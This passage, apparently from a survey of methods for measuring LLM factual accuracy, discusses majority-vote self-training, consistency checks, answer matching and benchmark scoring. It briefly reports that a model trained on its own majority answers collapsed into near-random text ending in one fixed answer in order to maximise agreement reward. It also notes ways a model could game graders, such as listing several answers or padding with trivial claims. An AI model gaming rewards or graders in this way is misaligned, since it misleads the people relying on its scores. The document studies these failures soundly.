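Majority answers can also serve as training labels when the correct answers are unknown. Zuo and colleagues called this test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*, 2025). For each unlabelled problem, the model produces 64 answers, and the most common one becomes the label. Training then rewards answers that match the label, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

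The gains on mathematics were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy more than tripled from 12.9% on the 2024 AIME problems and rose from 46.7% to about 83% on MATH-500. But it fell slightly on GPQA Diamond, from 29.1% to about 28%.

Much of the gain from training a model on its own majority answers comes from making it consistently give the answer it already gave most often. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 45% of the time and its most common wrong answer 40% of the time, this training can raise its accuracy on that problem to nearly 100%. If the percentages are reversed, accuracy can fall from 40% to nearly zero, and a wrong answer that used to appear in only some samples now appears in nearly every one.

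In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a similar method over longer training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on others. With two of the collections, training on majority answers reached about the same peak accuracy as training on correct answers. With the third, a harder set called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps of training on majority answers and then collapsed, while accuracy kept improving with training on correct answers.

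The collapse coincided with a sudden rise in agreement. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earned the maximum reward because the reward measured only agreement. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, and they recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

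Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some problems falls. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem during the training of three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Before training, the models could solve 44.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, and the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they previously couldn't solve at all. This comparison leaves out problems that a model solved occasionally at first and more reliably later, which probably account for much of the overall gain.

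The damage varied greatly between models. Llama-3.2-3B became less accurate on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the problems reliably, became less accurate on only 0.8%. On the problems Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won the vote in about 58% of the early training steps but almost never in the final third of training. Once a wrong answer consistently won the vote, the model rarely returned to the right one.

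Lin and colleagues found that they could detect when a model was about to settle on an answer, without an answer key, by tracking how often its majority answer changed from one training step to the next. These changes were common early on and became rare as the model settled. The measure does not show whether the answer is right. By weakening the training on unstable problems and giving a small reward to common minority answers, the researchers raised Llama's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%, and Qwen3-4B's from 57.6% to 59.7%.

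Rewarding variety has a similar limit. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses training mathematically for a single problem with *n* possible answers. In one version, an answer's reward equals its current probability, and a second term of strength *c* pulls all the probabilities toward equality. If *c* is below 1/*n*, the model almost always settles on whichever answer was most likely at the start. If *c* is above *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), all answers become equally likely. Between these boundaries, which are 0.10 and about 0.28 for ten possible answers, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

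A training term that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking by likelihood, so it can keep a right answer among the samples but can't move it ahead of a more likely wrong one. When Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers to training on MATH-500, more right answers remained among the samples, but a single answer was less likely to be right than without the bonus.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that, for questions with two possible answers, taking more samples makes the majority label more stable but doesn't correct a wrong one, which generally requires outside information.

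*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight in the vote to answers that pass a check with an external tool. It also reports that the share of problems where the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. Training on unchecked majority answers is therefore riskiest on the hardest problems, where people are also least likely to have an answer key.

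## Consistency across rewordings and between related tasks

Repeated sampling keeps the prompt fixed, so it can't show whether an answer depends on the exact wording of the question. Rewording a question without changing its meaning leaves the right answer the same, so a model whose answer changes, as in the example of Berlin and Hamburg, fails Nozick's second condition.

Models' answers do vary more when a question is reworded than when only the temperature changes. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested eight models on questions from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions. They asked each question in its original wording at several temperatures, and then in four paraphrases that changed the synonyms, word forms, sentence structure or conjunctions. All eight models were less consistent across the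 paraphrases. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, scored 82 out of 100 when only the temperature changed and 54 when the wording did. These models are old, so the gap may differ in size today.

### What each kind of change demands

Testers use many kinds of change. The table lists six, roughly from least to most demanding for the model.

| Change | Example | Response that passes |
|---|---|---|
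| Paraphrase | "When did Elizabeth I die?" becomes "What was the year of Elizabeth I's death?" | The same year |
| Translation | The tester asks the question in French | The same year |
| Reordered options | 1603 moves from option B to option D | D instead of B |
| Negation | "Did Elizabeth I die in 1603?" becomes "Is it false that Elizabeth I died in 1603?" | No instead of yes |
| Related question | "When did James succeed her?" | A year that fits the first answer |
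| Judging its own output | The model names a monarch who died in 1603, and the tester asks whether that monarch died in 1603 | Yes |

To answer consistently across paraphrases, a model only has to recognize the same question in other words. Across translations, it also has to connect names and facts between languages, even if nearly all the training text on the subject was in English. When the answer options are reordered, it has to follow an option's content rather than its position, and GPT-4.1 often failed to do this in Ding's test.

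Negation is a more demanding test than paraphrase because it changes the right answer. A program that prints "no" to every question about dangerous medicines would pass any number of paraphrases, but it would fail if asked whether a combination was safe rather than dangerous. Negation tests whether the answer depends on what is being asked, which is part of what Nozick's first condition requires.

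Related questions have different answers that must be consistent with each other. The tester needs to know how the answers are related, but not the answers themselves. When a model judges its own output, it has to apply the same standard when writing and when checking what it wrote.

### Contradictions prove errors, but agreement does not

Suppose a model says that Elizabeth I died in 1601, that James succeeded her in 1603, and that the English throne was never vacant between them. A tester who knows nothing about the Tudors can tell that at least one of these answers is wrong, though not which.

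Now suppose a second model gives 1601 for both the death and the succession, and answers that the throne was never vacant. These answers are consistent with each other, but both dates are wrong. The test that revealed the first model's inconsistency does not detect these errors.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, stated the general rule. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>* be questions and *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>n</sub>* their right answers, which may be unknown. A consistency check has the form

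*P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>*) ⇒ *Q*(*y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>n</sub>*)

where *P* is a relation between the questions and *Q* is a relation that the right answers must then satisfy. If *P* holds but the model's answers violate *Q*, at least one answer is wrong. In one of their examples, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If it says 40%, one of the two forecasts is wrong whatever happens in the matches.

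Consistency checks are most useful where nobody can supply the correct answers. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared the ratings before and after these changes. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 of them. Even a beginner who can't tell which side is winning can see that two ratings so far apart can't both be right.

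Language models made similar mistakes on other tasks. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether suspects should get bail, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record. That model is now several generations old, but the same test can be run on any model.

Contradictions also give a minimum error rate. Suppose a tester checks 100 separate pairs of related questions and finds 30 contradictions. At least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong, so the error rate is at least 15%. It could be much higher, because two wrong answers can be consistent. If the tester finds no contradictions, the minimum is zero, but every answer could still be wrong.

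*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on comparing items two at a time, for example by which came earlier or which lay further north. A model's answers contradict each other if they put A before B, B before C and C before A. The inconsistency score estimates the share of comparisons that the model would have to reverse to leave a single possible order. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best models in the test, scored between 1.1% and 9.5% on three sets of 20 items to be ordered by date.

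Twenty items make 190 pairs. A model that got every comparison backwards would put the items in a perfectly consistent order, from latest to earliest, and score 0% for inconsistency despite getting all 190 answers wrong. Lin and colleagues give another example, a model whose answers coherently describe a world where every country is at the North Pole and covers one square metre.

### Consistency and accuracy in forecasting

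Consistent answers may still be more likely to be right, even though consistency doesn't prove that they are. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) examined this with forecasts in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked language models for the probabilities of events that happened after the models' training data ended, so that only the researchers knew the outcomes. They then asked about logically related events and applied ten consistency checks.

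Their measure of inconsistency is the profit that someone could make by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance both to an event and to its not happening, and buys a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins. The model pays $1.20 for the two bets and gets back $1 whatever happens, so whoever sells it the bets gains 20 cents. The actual measure applies the same principle to a more elaborate betting market. A pair of forecasts fails the negation check if it is at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its not happening.

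OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from prediction markets and 52% of questions based on news articles. It failed the paraphrase check about as often (56% and 53%), even though negation demands more than paraphrase in principle.

Paleka and colleagues then compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score, where lower is better. A positive correlation means the more consistent models also made better forecasts.

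| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Correlation on market questions | Correlation on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | *A* and not-*A* add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of *A* have the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | *A*, times *B* given *A*, equals *A* and *B* together | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was the best guide to accuracy, perhaps because it is hard to pass without real information. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster that answered 50% to everything would pass the negation and paraphrase checks. But it would fail the conditional check, because it would give 50% for both events happening together, when its other answers imply 50% × 50% = 25%.

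The correlations come from a small group of models and may partly arise because better models are better at both tasks. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one consistency check more closely. The forecasts became more consistent on that check, but did not reliably improve on the other checks or in accuracy.

### Consistent errors on financial questions

Few studies have measured how often recent models give the same wrong answer to every version of a question. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) did so with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and is the source of Bahuguna's figure on the errors these two models share. The study used 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. Three are multiple-choice: the Chartered Market Technician exam and two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam. The fourth, FinQA, requires a calculation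 from financial tables and has no answer options.

They changed each question in up to ten ways and made three variants for each. The changes were:

- paraphrasing the question;
- translating it into Spanish, French or German;
- reordering the options;
- relabelling the options;
- rewording the wrong options;
- negating the question;
- swapping conditions that are interchangeable;
- adding true background information;
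- adding irrelevant text;
- varying the instructions for reasoning.

One language model wrote the variants and another checked them. Each observation consists of a model's answers to one original question and its three variants for one kind of change. There were 23,170 observations.

For multiple-choice questions, the consistency score is 1 − *H*/ln 4, where *H* is the entropy of the four answers. It equals 1 when all four are the same and 0 when all four differ. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.8 as high. They judged correctness by the model's answer to the question. The results were as follows.

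| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All observations | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had high consistency, so a tester who looked only for disagreement would miss most of the errors. Consistency was still related to correctness. About 90% of all observations had high consistency, compared with 60% of the errors, and the odds of an error were about eight times as high when consistency was low.

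Consistency is therefore useful as a filter. Keeping only the answers with high consistency cuts the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it also discards 1,577 right answers, about two for every error removed. A person could find 40% of the errors by checking only the rejected tenth of the answers, but the other 60% would remain among the accepted answers.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 77.7% of the high-consistency errors were identical across all the variants, and they take this as evidence of a stable preference for the wrong answer. The format of the questions may explain the figure. With four multiple-choice answers, a single different answer lowers the score to 0.59, so only four identical answers can reach 0.8. The published counts fit this explanation, since the three multiple-choice datasets contributed 942 of the 1,213 high-consistency errors, or 77.7%. The other 271 came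 from FinQA, where the answers may have matched in value without being written identically.

The scoring rule also makes the results look less sensitive to the threshold than they might otherwise be. High-consistency errors made up 7.2% of all observations at a threshold of 0.50 and 5.05% at 1.00. No multiple-choice score can fall between 0.59 and 1, so raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 can't change the multiple-choice results. None of this undermines the main finding, since a high-consistency multiple-choice error is the same wrong answer given four times.

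The share of errors with high consistency was 48% for the first level of the analyst exam, 58% for the second, 60% for the technician exam and 83% for FinQA. The FinQA figure is surprising because guesses seldom match on questions without answer options. The models may have misread a table in the same way each time. Faulty reference answers could also contribute.

No kind of change eliminated these errors for both models. After translation, 4.0% of GPT 5.5's observations and 4.3% of Claude's were consistent but wrong. The figures were 4.4% and 5.3% for reordered options, and 5.3% and 6.4% for paraphrases. The models differed most on negation, with 6.3% for GPT 5.5 and 0.2% for Claude. Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors on negated questions may have a different cause, such as the model failing to notice that the meaning has been reversed.

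Asking the other model would not have caught all of these errors either. Zhang and colleagues found that both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they both answered, compared with about 45 expected if the models had erred independently. The true excess may be larger than this reported factor of 3.5, because the expected number seems to include errors of every kind, while the 159 includes only consistent ones. The models shared 282 errors of every kind, and two models that were each consistently wrong about 5% of the time would share only about 12 consistent errors by chance. But the same question appears several times in the data, changed in different ways, so the 159 shared errors may involve far fewer than 159 questions.

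### Whether any rewording recovers the right answer

A tester with an answer key can use rewordings for another purpose, to find out whether a model that answered wrongly can produce the right answer at all. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with several different instructions and five settings for randomness. They then sorted the questions that a model had originally answered wrongly into three groups:

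- semantic illusion: at least one attempt gave the right answer;
- confabulation: no attempt gave the right answer, and the model never expressed uncertainty;
- expressed uncertainty: no attempt gave the right answer, but the model expressed uncertainty at least once.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

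When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% of errors, and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Many errors that had survived every rewording therefore came from questions on which the model would admit doubt if the prompt allowed it. However, a single admission among all the attempts was enough for a question to count as expressed uncertainty, so the model may still have answered confidently most of the time.

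About ten paraphrases were enough to sort most questions. The resulting groups matched those based on all 30 well, with a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. But the share of confabulations is only an upper bound on how often the model can't produce the right answer. Testing more rewordings can lower this share but not raise it, because one right answer is enough to reclassify an error as a semantic illusion.

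Luck can distort the results in the opposite direction, because a model can give one right answer in many attempts without knowing the answer. A model that guesses with 5% accuracy has a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent attempts. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not contain hints, but this doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

The right answers were also rare. On the typical question in the semantic illusion group, Gemma was right for 17% of the 30 paraphrases and Llama for 13%. A user without an answer key could not tell which answers were right, and a majority vote over the paraphrases would usually choose something else.

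Still, the distinction predicted which errors would be easy to correct. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers, giving each only the original question. When no prompt had invited uncertainty, the seven methods that relied on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations. A persistent error may therefore need new information, while rewording or another simple change is more likely to fix an error that already disappears under some wordings.

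### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense to Farquhar and colleagues, who used it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily, for example with the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues excluded misconceptions that a model repeats, falsehoods told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

In Farquhar and colleagues' sotorasib example, the model names the right protein in only some samples, and they call the wrong answers confabulations. Kim and colleagues would call them semantic illusions, because the model can also produce the right answer. If another model confidently named the same wrong protein every time, only Kim and colleagues would call it a confabulation.

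The definitions overlap. A model might confidently give a different wrong answer to every rewording, which would be a confabulation in both senses. A model can therefore be wrong on every rewording without making a self-consistent error, since its wrong answer can change between attempts. A claim that a method detects confabulations means little unless the reader knows which definition applies.

### When a model judges its own output

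Many automated systems have a model write something, such as code, and then check its own work for faults. The check is hard to interpret if the model applies different standards when writing and reviewing.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often the two standards match in ten models from five companies, using 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and heart attack. In each test, they asked a model to produce something with a specified property and then, in a separate prompt, to judge whether the result had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then had to solve its own question. In another, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, but later denied that the line had all of them. Such failures resemble "Potemkin understanding",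 in which a model can explain a concept but can't use it.

These tests need no answer key because they compare the model's answers only with each other. Scores are adjusted for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The average across models was 0.40 for the "none of the above" test and 0.89 for giving a valid example of a concept.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared this agreement with real mistakes. They used medical cases in which physicians had confirmed an error in a language model's answer, and recorded how often each of the ten models made the same error. This gave 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept. They used a statistical model to relate the rate of repeated errors to the agreement score, controlling for each model's accuracy on standard medical exam questions about the concept.

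Models with more consistent answers also reproduced more of the physicians' confirmed mistakes. The estimated coefficient was 1.116, so a consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. The *p*-value was 0.036 after accounting for correlation between results from the same model or the same concept.

Mancoridis and Hitzig no longer found the link when they compared concepts within a single model. The coefficient fell to 0.147, with a *p*-value of 0.66 and a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.8. If a model's answers were more consistent about heart attacks than about strokes, that did not show which subject it was more likely to get wrong.

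The study therefore has 440 observations, but the evidence for the link comes from differences between ten models. These models are not fully independent, since four are from OpenAI and two each are from Anthropic and Google. With so few models, one or two unusual ones can strongly affect the result, and the usual methods for calculating *p*-values are less reliable, so a *p*-value of 0.036 is weak evidence.

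The models also differ in many ways besides consistency, and some may be more inclined to say yes. In many of the tests, a model counts as consistent when it confirms that its output has the required property, so a model that approved everything would score well. The same tendency might lead it to approve poor medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure does not fully separate consistency from a tendency to agree.

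The link also became substantially weaker when the researchers left out one of the twelve tests, in which the model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges the explanation. A model that accepts incomplete explanations might well leave out a safety warning or fail to say when a patient needs urgent care, which were common mistakes in the medical cases. The result may therefore reflect a tolerance for incomplete answers more than consistency in general.

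The study gives buyers a reason not to choose a medical model just because its answers are consistent. It doesn't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes, or that a given model's consistent answers are less trustworthy than its inconsistent ones. Zhang and colleagues found that consistent answers were much more likely to be right, but they compared answers, whereas Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models. Even comparisons between models can give opposite results, since the more consistent forecasters in Paleka and colleagues' study were usually more accurate.

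A controlled experiment could test whether consistency itself causes mistakes. Researchers could train several versions of one model to differ in how often they agree with their own output, keep everything else as similar as possible, and compare the versions' mistakes on the same medical cases.

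## Open-ended questions checked against outside facts

Checking answers against an outside source can catch a model that wrongly dates Elizabeth I's death to 1601 however the question is worded. In an open-ended test, the tester chooses questions, gets the model to answer in its own words, splits long answers into separate claims, finds a reference for each claim, and grades how well the two match. A mistake at any step can change the score even if the model stays the same.

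### How answer options raise scores

Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade, but the options can raise a model's score. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions without seeing the options, and each question has four. If it guesses at random on the other 40, it will get about 70 right in all, or about 80 if it can first rule out two wrong options on each.

The wording of the options can also give the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on.

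| Test | Options per question | Accuracy by chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% |

In one biology question from MMLU-Pro, the right option is far longer than the other nine. In a question about a change in entropy, nine options end in the unit J/K and the right one is "0". Adding options doesn't necessarily make the answer harder to guess. MMLU-Pro's designers used GPT-4 Turbo to expand MMLU's four options to ten, but accuracy with the question hidden is 31 percentage points above chance on MMLU-Pro, compared with 14 on MMLU.

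The experiment shows that the cues exist, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary model relies on them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that also sees the question may ignore the cues.

The labels on the options can matter too. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions about images, using 48 prompt formats that differed only in details such as letters or numbers, dots or brackets, and commas or line breaks. In the most extreme case, changing the format moved a model called LLaVA-OV from second-last to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 percentage points. Open-ended questions avoid this problem because they have no options to label.

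Multiple-choice options can also hide what a model knows. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, note that a model may answer correctly in its own words and still pick a wrong option. They trained a probe to predict the right option from the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B. On TruthfulQA, the probe was right about 80% of the time and the model only 59%. On tests of scientific knowledge, their accuracy hardly differed. The gap on TruthfulQA may overstate the model's hidden knowledge, because a trained probe can also learn cues in the options, and both versions of TruthfulQA contain strong cues.

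### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a model is given only the question and answers in its own words. A second model then receives the question, the answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers match. Unlike a grader without a reference, the second model doesn't need knowledge of the subject.

They first tested the method on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems for which a rule-based program can check free-form answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and they compared the program's verdicts with those of several other grading methods. They measured agreement with Scott's *π*, which corrects for chance with the same formula as the *κ* of Goel and colleagues, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Here the agreement expected by chance is *m*² + (1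 − *m*)², where *m* is the share of answers marked right, averaged over the two graders.

The correction matters because raw agreement can make a useless grader look good. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader who marks every answer right will agree with the truth 70% of the time. But *m* is then 0.85, the agreement expected by chance is 0.745, and *π* is about −0.18.

| Way of grading Qwen2.5-7B | *π* |
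|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model that matched answers to a reference did better than a 671-billion-parameter model that had no reference. Of the wrong verdicts from multiple choice, 85% gave credit for a problem that the tested model had failed to solve without options.

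Programs can't reliably check answers written in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded them by hand. They used web searches and calculators to mark 800 answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and 792 to questions from GPQA Diamond. They kept only the questions they judged to make sense without the options and to have only one right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

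On these questions, the larger matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3 models came close. Models that graded without the reference did worse. For two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked correct. Because the human graders also worked from the reference, their agreement with the matching models is evidence that models can compare answers reliably, but it doesn't show that the references are right.

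Removing the answer options changed scores and rankings. On the GPQA Diamond questions, scores fell by over 20%, and the best model reached about 60%. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up the rankings, while WizardLM 2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output moved down. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies optimize models like the first three for conversation, which would help them answer without options. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer answers when they had options.

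A model might get credit under answer matching by listing several possible answers. Under the grading instructions, an answer matches if it contains at least as much information as the reference, even if it also mentions other possible answers. A reply of "1601, 1602 or 1603" might therefore be marked correct when the reference is 1603. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could exploit this. They advise reporting multiple-choice results as well, since a model that does well only under answer matching may be exploiting the grader.

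### Short questions with one answer

Many multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following options is correct?", can't be answered without their options. Wei and colleagues wrote the SimpleQA questions from the start to be answered briefly, with no options to choose from. Short answers are easier to grade, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gives accurate short answers may not be accurate in a long text.

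Even short questions need careful selection. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that knew little about Colombia could lose up to 2.7 percentage points for that reason alone. To build SimpleQA Verified, they kept only one question per source page, which removed 1,231 questions, and then removed others that closely resembled each other. They also dropped 809 questions because the source websites restrict how AI companies may use their content.

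After balancing the topics, Haas and colleagues had 1,218 questions left. They dropped 145 of these, about 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. They also replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges. For example, the reference longitude for Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, is 33.7738 degrees, and they accept anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022.

This last change raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6, which was the best result of any model in September 2025.

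To find faults in the grading, they had a language model grade each answer ten times at a temperature of 2.0, then read the answers on which its grades disagreed most. In one, a model said that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify three stars a minute, or 180 an hour, but the reference answer was 200 an hour. In another, a model said it could find no Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, born in 1988. A grader could count this as a wrong answer, because he exists, or as a refusal to answer. This check would miss a mistake that the grader made all ten times, just as repeated sampling misses an error that a model makes consistently.

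One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests a model's memory with questions on subjects that interest many users. Each answer must be supported by Wikipedia and must not change over time, so a question might ask who was the US president in 1995 but not who is president now. These rules make the reference answers more dependable, but they exclude current events and subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. Like SimpleQA, the test leaves out questions that models found easy.

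### Scoring a model that declines to answer

Accuracy does not distinguish a wrong answer from "I don't know", although a wrong answer can do much more harm. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, so both have 50% accuracy. Model A guesses wrong on the other 50, while Model B gives 10 wrong answers and declines to answer 40 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 50 |
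| Wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 50% | 83% |
| F1 score | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Right minus wrong | 0 | 40 |

Both versions of SimpleQA use the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. If a model attempts *a* of *n* questions and gets *c* right,

*F*1 = 2*c* / (*n* + *a*)

Whether a model should guess depends on how it is scored. If only accuracy counts, it should always guess. A guess raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, which is about 31% for Model B. If the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

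*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test that penalizes wrong answers in this last way. The company Artificial Analysis runs the test, which covers business, the humanities, science, health, law and software. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones or declines every question. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

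A model can do well on this test by knowing more or by guessing less. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the early lead of Anthropic's models to their few wrong guesses, and the strong results of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. Two Google models later had results similar to the example of Models A and B. In results that Artificial Analysis published by March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had 56% accuracy and a net score of 16, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 55% accuracy and a net score of 33. Gemini 3 Pro must therefore have been wrong on about 40% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 22%.

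In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These scores are therefore not comparable with the 44 that GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September, got on the old version.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, 68%. The published figures imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, and that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. So for every 100 questions, Fable gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is the safer choice for someone who can't check the answers, but a researcher who will check them all may prefer Fable.

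Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct. The rate can mislead on its own, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small probably could answer few of the questions correctly, in which case it must have declined most of them.

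### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography can contain both true and false claims, so grading it as a whole gives little information about its accuracy. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which breaks a long answer into short claims and checks each against a collection of texts. The score is the share of claims that the texts support.

Suppose a model writes, "Elizabeth I, the daughter of Henry VIII and Anne Boleyn, was born in Greenwich in 1533 and died in Richmond in 1601." This sentence makes six claims, about her father, her mother, and the place and year of her birth and death. Only the year of her death is wrong, so the score is 5/6, or 83%.

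Splitting an answer into separate claims can lose part of its meaning. The sentence "Elizabeth had Mary, Queen of Scots, executed because Mary had married Lord Darnley" contains two true claims, that Elizabeth had Mary executed and that Mary had married Darnley. If the splitter keeps only these, the false explanation is lost. Nobody can check a claim such as "He won it in 2010" until the splitter replaces "he" and "it" with the names of the person and the prize.

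A model can also raise its score by adding trivial claims, for example that Elizabeth was a woman and a queen. It could get 100% by giving one safe fact and stopping. Giordano and Razniewski point out in *Beyond Questions* (2026) that FActScore and its successors measure the accuracy of what a model states but don't account for what it leaves out.

### Asking for everything a model knows

Giordano and Razniewski's own test, BeQu, measures both. They prompt the model for all the information it has about a subject instead of asking fixed questions. This reduces the designers' influence, since fixed questions cover only what somebody thought to ask.

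They drew 10,000 subjects at random from Wikipedia article titles, leaving out short articles and using a language model to filter out ambiguous or uninformative subjects. For each subject, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents, then used a language model to extract short statements of fact from them.

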